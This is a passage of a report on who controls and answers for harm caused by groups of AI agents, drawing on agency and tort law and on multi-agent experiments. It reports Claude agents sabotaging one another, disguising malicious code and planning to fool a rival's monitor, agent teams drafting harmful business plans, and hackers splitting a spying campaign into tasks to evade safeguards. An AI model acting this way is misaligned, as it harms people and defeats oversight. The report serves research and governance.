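# Shared responsibility and control in groups of AI agents: what agency, liability and corporate law offer

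## AI agents that work in groups, and the legal terms used about them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with limited human involvement. Such agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent receives a task, splits it, and passes the parts to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. When the group causes harm, someone must determine which people and firms had control over what went wrong, and which of them must pay. Lawyers faced the same problem with employees, contractors and companies long before computers, and much of the debate about AI agents is an attempt to reuse their answers.

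Scholars have not settled what counts as an AI agent. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found two broad approaches. Some writers treat an AI agent as a tool that pursues goals on its own, while others treat it as the agent of a particular person, a description that borrows from law.

### How a group of agents fits together

Most current agents are built around a language model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the other components as written instructions, memory, a capacity to plan, tools and protocols. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example to edit a database or make a payment. Protocols are shared formats for communication, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents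 to each other. Whoever sets up the agent decides separately which actions it may take and how far it may choose its own steps.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), it can do the work itself, use a subagent with known abilities, turn to another agent it has an established record with, or try one it has never worked with. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes commercial developer tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in which a single instruction can already start a team of subagents, and Google's subagents can use tools without asking the user to confirm each step.

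The expected size of these groups has grown quickly. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) did not expect groups of a hundred or more agents to become practical soon. In October 2026, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar about a task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human could easily reconstruct the chain of decisions (*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, 2026).

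Mistakes can spread along these chains. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing agents further down the supply chain to order far too much or too little stock. Tomašev and colleagues partly explain this with a term from organisation studies, the "zone of indifference", meaning the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. A model generally complies with a request unless it triggers the model's safety training, so if agent A slightly misunderstands the user, agents B and C are likely to pass the misunderstanding on.

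### Who can change what

Engineers usually sort groups of agents by how work flows among them. IMDA names three patterns: agents that work one after another, agents under a supervising agent, and "swarms" of agents that work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed. Sorting them by ownership is more useful for questions of responsibility, because ownership largely determines who can inspect and alter an agent.

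In a nested arrangement, an orchestrator starts subagents inside one product. In a cooperating arrangement, one firm runs several separate agents, perhaps from different vendors. In IMDA's example, some agents in a factory manage machines and others manage inventory, and their interaction causes a bottleneck that nobody planned. In the third arrangement, agents with different owners interact, as when one company's agent hires another company's agent.

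Four kinds of parties are involved in these groups. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers a service built on it. The user, a person or a firm, gives the service its tasks. Outside providers run tools or agents that the group uses. The table lists what each party can change.

| | Nested | Cooperating under one owner | Interacting under different owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and built-in safeguards of the model | The same, for each agent on its model | The same, for each agent on its model |
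| Deployer | Instructions, tools, whether the orchestrator may start subagents | Its own product, seldom another vendor's | Its own product, and which outside agents it can reach |
| User | The task, permissions, spending limits, points where a human must approve | The same, plus which agent may pass work to which | The same for its own agents, plus whether to allow outside agents and on what contract |
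| Outside provider | Any tools or data it supplies | Any tools or data it supplies | Its own agent's instructions, tools and checks |

These labels vary, and IMDA calls the firm that uses the agents, listed as the user in the table, the "deploying organisation". IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority issued Updated Model AI Governance Framework* (2026). The new version separates the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

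Even within a single product, users have less control over subagents than over the head agent. Gabison and Xian, who call this "diminished control", note that subagents are further removed from the user and that a human overseer may communicate only with the head agent. Users have the least control over an agent that another company owns. They can do little except negotiate the contract, ask for records of what the agent did, or decline to use it. Where a provider does not offer such controls, IMDA advises firms to narrow the task or build the function themselves.

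### An invented case: the hotel group's purchasing agent

In this invented case, a hotel group buys supplies through a purchasing agent. A vendor (the deployer) sells the agent, which runs on a developer's language model. Hotel staff ask the agent for electric heaters. Acting as orchestrator, it finds a supplier, starts a subagent to check the paperwork, and hires a certification agent run by an outside company to confirm that the heaters have a fire-safety certificate.

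The certification agent reports a certificate that does not exist. The checking subagent approves the report. The purchasing system then alerts hotel staff that the certificate number is not in the public register, but they ignore the alert and the order goes through. One of the heaters starts a fire, and the shop next door loses $1,000,000. The heaters' manufacturer has gone out of business, so the shopkeeper has to seek compensation from someone else.

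The case combines two arrangements, since the checker is nested in the vendor's product and the certification agent has a different owner. The ignored alert is a common kind of failure. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well. Baker McKenzie notes that the revised framework suggests tracking how often and how quickly humans override their agents.

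### The legal vocabulary

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A third party is anyone outside that relationship who deals with the agent or is harmed by the agent's actions. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. The shopkeeper is a third party who has no contract with any of the companies involved, so the shopkeeper's claim is in tort.

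Judges made most tort and agency law in the United States, and it differs from state to state. Gabison and Xian therefore start from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute summarises judge-made law. Courts often follow a Restatement but do not have to.

AI companies use some of these legal terms differently. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for those whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly sets out a ranking, the "chain of command", to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. These rules concern which instructions a model should follow and do not make Anthropic or OpenAI a principal in the legal sense.

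A legal agency relationship requires the agreement of both sides, and Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents cannot give theirs. If they are right, the hotel group's software is not an agent in the strict legal sense, and agency law, including the rules for human agents who appoint subagents, applies to it only by analogy.

### Why nobody can sue an AI agent

A legal person is a human, or an entity such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An AI agent is not a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang explain that US courts treat the capacity to sue or be sued as a threshold question, and that current law classifies AI as property. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood.

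Mukherjee and Chang also cite court decisions, which give weaker support. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law, and in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) another held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. Both cases concern who may hold or assert a right, not who can be a defendant. A closer parallel is the rule that when an animal causes harm, the victim sues its owner or keeper. Weinstock, with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, has based a proposal on that parallel. Farrar reports that they would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether some person or organisation can answer for them. They would call dangerous systems with nobody to answer for them "wolves", after the animals that medieval England set out to eliminate.

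*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for ways to hold an AI system itself accountable, or an entity associated with it, such as an owner "if one can be found". Legal scholars have also proposed the "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AI agents would run.

Until something of that kind exists, only a human or a company can be held liable, and Mukherjee and Chang doubt that one always will be. In their hypothetical, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts subagents that copy protected material on a large scale. Neither the agent nor its subagents can be sued. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool. But the example depends largely on copyright law, where direct liability requires a deliberate act of copying. The shopkeeper would need to show only that someone was careless,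 not that anyone meant to start a fire.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for a fire may be asking what caused it, who had control, who is morally to blame or who is legally liable, and the answers differ.

The standard test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. By that test, the false report, the careless check, the ignored alert and even the developer's decision to license its model are all causes in the purchasing case. But as the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people in organisations can often say that somebody else would have done the same thing. If that excuse worked for one of them, it would work for all of them, so an act can still count as a cause even if another would have replaced it.

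Control is the power to direct or stop the conduct, and far fewer parties had it. Hotel staff could have cancelled the order. The certification company could have made its agent check the register before answering. The developer could have trained a different model, but it had no control over this purchase.

Thompson holds a person morally responsible for an outcome only if the person's act or omission was a cause of it and the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse. A manager who did not foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible if the manager should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This matters for AI agents because the vendor could not have predicted this false certificate, but people in the business know that language models sometimes make things up.

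Legal liability is an obligation to compensate that a court will enforce, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. An employer normally pays for harm caused by an employee's careless driving on the job, even if the employer chose the driver carefully. Mukherjee and Chang give a much older example from Roman law. A slave was not a legal person, but a master who let a slave manage a fund was liable for dealings connected with it, up to the fund's value. If the master had ordered the deal, the liability was unlimited.

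### The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap

The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson described it in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* revives Nissenbaum's concern for AI agents, warning that responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Punishing individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the result, while punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson later proposed appointing specific people in advance, independent and well informed, to oversee an organisation's design, so that it is clear whom to blame if they leave a known flaw in place. Thompson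 concedes the irony that this adds more hands.

The "responsibility gap" is a separate problem that can arise even with one machine and one owner. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people cannot justly be held responsible for what they do not control. If a machine works as specified, its operator is responsible for the results; if it is defective, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, causing great loss. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

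Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is stronger for moral responsibility, because a legislature can make an owner pay for what an unpredictable lift does, just as Roman law made masters pay for what their slaves did. The responsibility gap is also narrower than it first looks when the type of error is familiar, as with invented certificates.

Both difficulties can occur at once in a group of agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies both to AI agents, and counts the system's standing instructions, the user's request, the tools and the other agents among the many hands. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) places the problem in the hierarchy, where an orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its subagents' reasoning, and a subagent controls its own step without knowing the wider context. *Agents of Chaos*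 (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who made the initial request, or the deploying organisation should be held responsible when agents trigger one another.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of humans and AI agents acting together, once the agents' autonomy passes a calculable threshold, there may be no identifiable participant with enough causal involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility. This result applies only to responsibility that requires both conditions. A rule that makes an employer or owner pay requires neither of the person who pays, so the proof does not rule it out.

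*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) accepts that no single agent may be fully responsible for what a group does, but treats the problem as solvable because company law already holds a firm liable as one entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. This approach works best when one firm owns all the agents. In the purchasing case, four companies are each in charge of a part, with no firm in charge of the whole.

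## What experiments show about groups of AI agents

Most AI safety research has tested one agent at a time. It therefore doesn't show whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together, or whether anyone can tell afterwards which agent went wrong. Researchers have begun to study both questions, mostly in simulated businesses and on software tasks.

### One agent against a team

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. They call such a team an "AI organization". Its agents have different roles, message each other and work towards one goal. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results concern its model Claude Opus 4.1.

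In ten of the twelve jobs, a client asks a simulated consultancy for a business plan, and harming people would be profitable. The researchers based the scenarios on real US enforcement actions. One draws on Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement of claims that the lender had charged minority borrowers more. The consultancy's agents are managers, specialists and "interns" who do small tasks such as searching the web. They email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal.

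The other two jobs went to a simulated software team, in which a project manager splits the work and coding agents approve each other's contributions. One was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles, using data in which false stories tend to attract more views. The other was to build a system that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. No solution could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one.

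In the consultancy jobs, the single agent also received a list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among consultants. This made it less likely that role-play alone would explain any difference. In the software jobs, the single agent had extra rounds of work to make up for having no colleagues. The researchers ran each consultancy job 15 times and each software job 50 times.

Seven language models from different providers graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, so it measured whether the agents followed principles set by their own developer. For the software jobs, the researchers instead ran the finished code on new data and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

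With Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy jobs, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Some of that gap came from refusals, because a single agent that turned the job down scored 6.86 on average. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The lending job is an example of what the scores measure. The bank mentioned in its request that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who kept extending their loans and paying late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. A team of agents proposed seeking customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, offering them refinancing that would keep them borrowing for longer, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

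A language model might give a proposal credit for careful wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals. They asked the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, without telling them whether a team or a single agent had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38. That gap is large, though somewhat smaller than the one from the language models, which had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were online workers rather than ethicists, and only one rated each proposal, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed.

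### How the ethical constraint got lost

Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. The first is that splitting a task narrows what each agent considers. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to search the web or project revenues did their part without considering such concerns. If a manager left a constraint out of a subtask, the constraint tended to disappear.

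In one run of the news job, an agent wrote documentation saying the system should minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote ranking code that gave higher priority to articles with higher misinformation scores. False stories made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The researchers say neither agent could see the inconsistency in the other's work, but the coding agents shared a codebase, so one of them could presumably have checked. The ranking error may also have been an ordinary programming mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that failures of competence can turn into failures of ethics.

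The other cause is poor coordination. Some consultancy agents emailed objections to what the team was doing, but colleagues busy with their own subtasks ignored these emails and then left the objectors out of later ones. Other agents were too accommodating and passed on an unethical suggestion after adding a warning to it. The lending plan's documents for regulators were produced this way, after agents had raised concerns.

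Review by another agent did not reliably help. In another run of the news job, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is another agent's job.

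That suspicion comes from reading transcripts. The researchers did not compare teams with and without reviewers, and they left purpose-built remedies, such as an agent that monitors the others, to future work. Their results are evidence against relying on routine peer approval, but a reviewer with a specific duty to look for harm might do better.

### Where the gap shrinks

Rearranging the team made little difference. The researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat and random structures. Putting managers in charge slightly lowered both business and ethics scores. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

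The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the difference between the team and the single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent.

| Job | Team's lead on business, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 | Team's deficit on ethics, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.550 | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
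| News recommendations | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.154 | 0.007 |

In the consultancy and sepsis jobs, the ethical gap between the team and the single agent almost closed, but the team also lost most of its business advantage. In the news job, Opus 4.5 made the single agent and the team more ethical by the same amount, so the team stayed as far behind the single agent as before. Better training of the individual model can evidently fix the team's behavior, but a firm cannot rely on this for a job it has not tested.

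The results for the other three models are less clear. Shen and colleagues report similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, although their appendix describes its business scores as similar for teams and single agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, which left little room for a gap. Teams of GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and a single agent frequently did better on business. Because Claude's constitution is an odd standard for OpenAI's models, the researchers graded those models again with a rubric from OpenAI's Model Spec. Teams and single agents then differed in only some scenarios, including the lending job.

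The researchers also note that they studied only two kinds of organisation, and that other designs might make a group more ethical than its members. They add that enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that real projects involve far more documents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave their summary a more cautious title, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, which fits the results better. In it, they conclude that single-agent safety results "do not certify multi-agent deployments".

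A hacking group known as GTG-1002 has already exploited the same weakness. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how the group had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The hackers split the work to get around the safeguards, whereas the constraint in the simulated consultancy disappeared without anyone intending it.

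### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a group of agents fails, its developers want to identify which agent made the crucial mistake and at which step. Computer scientists call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a failure attribution benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

The benchmark defines an agent's mistake in a failed run as "decisive" if correcting that one action would have made the run succeed, assuming that the earlier steps stayed the same and the later steps went right. The responsible agent is the one that made the earliest decisive mistake.

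This is close to the legal test of causation, except that courts do not simply pick the earliest act that meets the test. In the hotel group's case, the benchmark's rule would assign all the blame to the certification agent and none to the checking subagent, even though a competent check would have exposed the false report.

Even experts found the labelling hard. Three of them spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and deciding which mistake was most serious was partly subjective.

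Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a language model, mainly GPT-4o. When given a whole log at once, the model identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time for the automatically generated systems and 12% for the one built by hand. The best method for finding the exact step, which showed the model one step at a time, succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, and accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

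The model did better at spotting patterns. It correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across all the failures of the hand-built system. That helps an engineer decide what to repair, but a shopkeeper who has had one fire needs to know what happened in that particular run.

### Better scores in 2026, and what they measure

Newer models still struggle to find mistakes that arise naturally. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in long runs. The best results were 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. Each run involved a single agent, so the models did not have to work out which agent had done what. Scout, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human labels, did better than all six. Anthropic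 has since released stronger models, which may also do better.

Some benchmarks produce far higher scores. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs that researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run. They kept only runs that failed because of the inserted error, so the cause of each failure is known. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 finds the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs by one agent system, which plays text games.

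But the same audit found that a classifier that reads the reasoning at each step in isolation picks the step with the inserted mistake in 95% to 100% of runs from two systems. The inserted mistakes evidently look odd in themselves, so a program can spot them without tracing what led to the failure. On another benchmark, with both inserted and natural mistakes, such a classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted ones but worse on the natural ones. A score near 100% on inserted mistakes is therefore no reason to expect similar accuracy after a real accident.

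When agents vote on which of them was at fault, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In one test condition in *POIROT* (2026), the agents followed one another. With a DeepSeek model on a stock-trading task, 55% of votes in that condition were unanimous, compared with 1% under the full procedure, and accuracy was 30.4 points lower.

Some failures have no culprit of the kind these benchmarks are designed to identify. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed failed runs on a test that depends on the final state of a database. The study looked for the first change an agent made after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most of the failures contained no such change, because the agent had left something undone. A court could use a log to establish that nobody acted, but it would still have to decide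 who should have acted.

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a wrong step also made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. An investigator who stops at the last visible error will therefore often miss the error that caused it. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) recommends that researchers identify sets of responsible agents and how much each contributed, rather than look for a single point of responsibility.

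### When agents serve different people

In all these studies, the agents share a goal. Agents with different owners may have conflicting goals, and there is less evidence about who causes the harm in those cases. One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to this situation. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one piece of software on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first.

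The agents soon assumed, with every model Anthropic tested, that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its own software report that it was written in a rival's language, so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

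The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some of these came only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The experiment shows that an agent may plant misleading evidence in a log, so an investigator cannot assume the log is accurate. This is one reason for the signed records discussed later. The experiment did not measure whether an outsider could have identified the saboteur. The three agents also came from one developer and had no real owners, so agents from competing companies might behave differently.

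Another of Anthropic's experiments resembles the case of the false fire certificate. An agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The purchasing agent had only one report, so it would have had to check the public register to find a contradiction.

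Honest agents can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members had pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A later section discusses the legal problem that arises when knowledge is split across a group in this way.

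### What this means for the shopkeeper's claim

Suppose the shopkeeper sues the vendor, and the vendor shows that its orchestrator and its checking subagent each passed every safety test. Given the results from Shen and colleagues, this is weak evidence that the two were safe together. The shopkeeper can argue that a careful vendor would have tested them as a group, doing the job they were sold for. This argument is weaker for the certification agent, because the vendor would have needed another company's cooperation to test it thoroughly.

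The order of events does not settle who was at fault either. Hotel staff acted last, but the false certificate had already been issued. Making the first mistake does not make the certification company solely to blame, because singling out the earliest mistake, as the benchmarks do, is only a convention.

US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A tool that finds the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs cannot meet that standard by itself. The shopkeeper would therefore need good records, or a rule that makes the owner of a group of agents liable whichever agent erred.

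## Passing authority to subagents and serving several principals

In the purchasing case, the orchestrator hired a certification agent that nobody at the hotel group had chosen. Human agents often pass work on in the same way, and agency law has long had rules about when they may do so and who is responsible for the result. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) sets out the US rules. Suppose first that a human buyer had done everything the orchestrator did.

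### Agreement and authority

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the definition of agency in section 1.01 of the Restatement. Agency arises when the principal shows, through words or conduct (a "manifestation"), that the agent is to act for it and under its control, and the agent agrees. If the hotel group asks a human buyer to get some heaters and the buyer says yes, the buyer is its agent. The relationship is also "fiduciary", meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first.

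Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. It covers the principal's express instructions and whatever else the agent reasonably understands to be necessary to carry them out (§ 2.02). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. It has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and the boss does not mention a courier or a price. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so. In a variation from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the boss sets a limit of $100. An assistant who spends $150 anyway has exceeded that authority and would have to pay the extra $50.

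A request for hotel heaters plausibly includes making sure they are safe, so the human buyer would have had authority to check the fire-safety certificate. It is less clear that the buyer could have had someone else check it.

Apparent authority protects third parties. A principal may have to honour a deal it never approved if its own words or conduct led the third party to reasonably believe that the agent could make the deal. Riedl and Desai mention job titles, business cards and email signatures as typical grounds for this belief. If the hotel group had made the buyer its "purchasing manager", the certification company could probably insist on its fee, even if the hotel group had privately told the buyer not to hire anyone. If the buyer had neither actual nor apparent authority, the certification company could sue the buyer for its loss, because agents implicitly guarantee that they have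 the authority they claim (§ 6.10).

An agent who hides that they are acting for a principal becomes personally bound by the contract. The third party could assess only the agent's finances, so it may hold the agent to the deal. With AI agents, the certification company might not know whether its customer is the hotel group or the software vendor. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they act for.

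### When an agent may appoint a subagent

An agent normally may not hand the job to someone else. English lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, roughly "a delegate cannot delegate". The Restatement allows two exceptions (§ 3.15, comment c). An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe that the principal consents. It may also appoint one in an emergency, when it cannot feasibly reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

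The emergency exception would not help the buyer. The order could have waited until the next morning, and hotel staff were reachable, since the purchasing system later sent them an alert. Developers should be careful about building this exception into software. Almost every human is slow to reply compared with an agent that works in seconds, but a slow reply does not make communication unfeasible.

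Consent depends on what the hotel group did when it set up the product. If it switched on a setting that allows outside services, or approved a list of certifiers, it consented. If it did neither, buying a product whose manual describes subagents is good evidence that it accepted the product's own checking subagent, but much weaker evidence that it accepted an agent run by a company it had never heard of. The vendor might point to a clause in its terms of service, which hotel staff may not have read.

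The test of consent depends on what the agent believes, and Kolt notes that finding out what an AI agent believes is difficult and controversial. A court could partly avoid this difficulty by asking what a reasonable buyer would have concluded from the same instructions. The AI AGENT Act, a bill from US Senator Mark Warner, would also reduce the guesswork for consumers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require consumer-facing agents to operate under documented authorisation that is limited in scope and that the user can revoke.

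### Who answers for the certification company

By definition, a subagent is someone "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal" (§ 3.15(1)). If the human buyer had appointed an inspector as a subagent and the inspector had invented a certificate, the hotel group could hold the buyer responsible without showing that the buyer chose the inspector carelessly.

Not everyone an agent hires is a subagent. According to the Restatement's commentary, it is often unclear whether someone is an agent of one party, an agent of several, a subagent, or a service provider who is nobody's agent (§ 3.14, comment c). A company can even change roles during one deal. The table shows why the classification matters to the hotel group.

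| If the certification company is | Who answers to the hotel group for the false report |
|---|---|
| A subagent of the buyer | The buyer and the certification company |
| An agent that the buyer engaged directly for the hotel group | The certification company; the buyer only for its own mistakes, such as a careless choice |
| An independent business that sells a service | The certification company, under its contract or for negligence; the buyer only for its own mistakes |

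The supplier of the fire-safety report is probably best described as an independent business. An agent works under the principal's control, whereas a fire-safety report is worth having only if the customer does not control its findings. On that view, the buyer bought a service and did not pass on any authority, so the ban on delegation does not apply. The only question is whether buying the service was a reasonable part of ordering heaters, and it probably was.

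The checking subagent fits the legal definition much better, because it did part of the orchestrator's job under the orchestrator's instructions. If both had been human, the orchestrator would have been responsible to the hotel group for the checker's careless approval.

### Several principals at once

Two or more people may appoint the same agent to act for them in the same transaction, which makes them coprincipals (§ 3.16). Suppose the hotel group and a neighbouring hotel asked one buyer to order heaters for both. The buyer would owe loyalty to each, and would face a conflict if the supplier had enough heaters for only one. One solution is to get every principal's consent. Kolt points out that this would be impractical for a popular AI system, which may have millions of users.

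A subagent can also acquire coprincipals. If the buyer put in some of its own money and became a joint purchaser with the hotel group, an inspector the buyer had appointed could become the agent of both (§ 3.14, comment b).

The software vendor and the model's developer both influence the purchasing agent, but that does not make them coprincipals with the hotel group. Neither is buying heaters, and the hotel group never agreed to share an agent with them. Coprincipals can settle their conflicts by consent because they know about one another, but the hotel group may not know what the vendor has told the purchasing agent to do.

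### Where the chain breaks

In the actual case the buyer was software, not a human as assumed so far. Under section 1.04(5) of the Restatement, only a "person" can be a principal or an agent. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the orchestrator cannot agree to act for the hotel group, guarantee its authority to the certification company, or be legally responsible for its checking subagent.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that current AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. An earlier version, *Agents Aren't Agents*, explains why they cannot be legal subagents either. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it. Software has no assets to pay damages with, and developers' instructions override those of users.

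The responsibility must therefore fall on a person, and *Agents Aren't Agents* assigns it to the service provider. In its example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent, and the software is only the tool it uses. If the hotel group's vendor is like LitAI, it is the hotel group's agent and is responsible for what the orchestrator and the checker do, as it would be for its own acts. If the certification company was a subagent, the vendor is responsible for that company's acts as well. Every link in the chain is then a company that the hotel group can sue.

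But another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. When a programmer has the coding tool Cursor update a blog, no agency relationship arises, because Cursor does not act in its own name. The vendor could argue that its product is the same kind of tool. If that is right, the hotel group itself hired the certification company, and the vendor only sold software that may have been defective.

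The examples are confusing by the paper's own account, and the answer would probably depend on how the vendor runs its business. A vendor that picks suppliers, places orders through its own accounts and promises to buy on its customers' behalf resembles LitAI. One that licenses software to run under the hotel group's accounts and settings resembles Cursor. In either case, these rules determine what the hotel group can claim from those who worked for it. Tort law determines whether a principal must compensate an outsider such as the shopkeeper, which a later section covers.

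### Kolt's four problems

Agency law also exists to prevent trouble, and Kolt asks how much it can still prevent when the agent is software. Kolt begins with four problems that principals have always had with agents and finds all four in AI agents.

The agent usually knows more than the principal. The hotel group could not easily judge how well the product read fire-safety paperwork, either before buying it or after it had done the job. A human agent has a duty to report important facts that the agent knows or should know. That duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what it "knows".

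It is hard to determine what an agent is authorized to do because instructions are always incomplete. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying the website, customers or marketing methods. Human agents must interpret their instructions reasonably, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt discusses, as one remedy, training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

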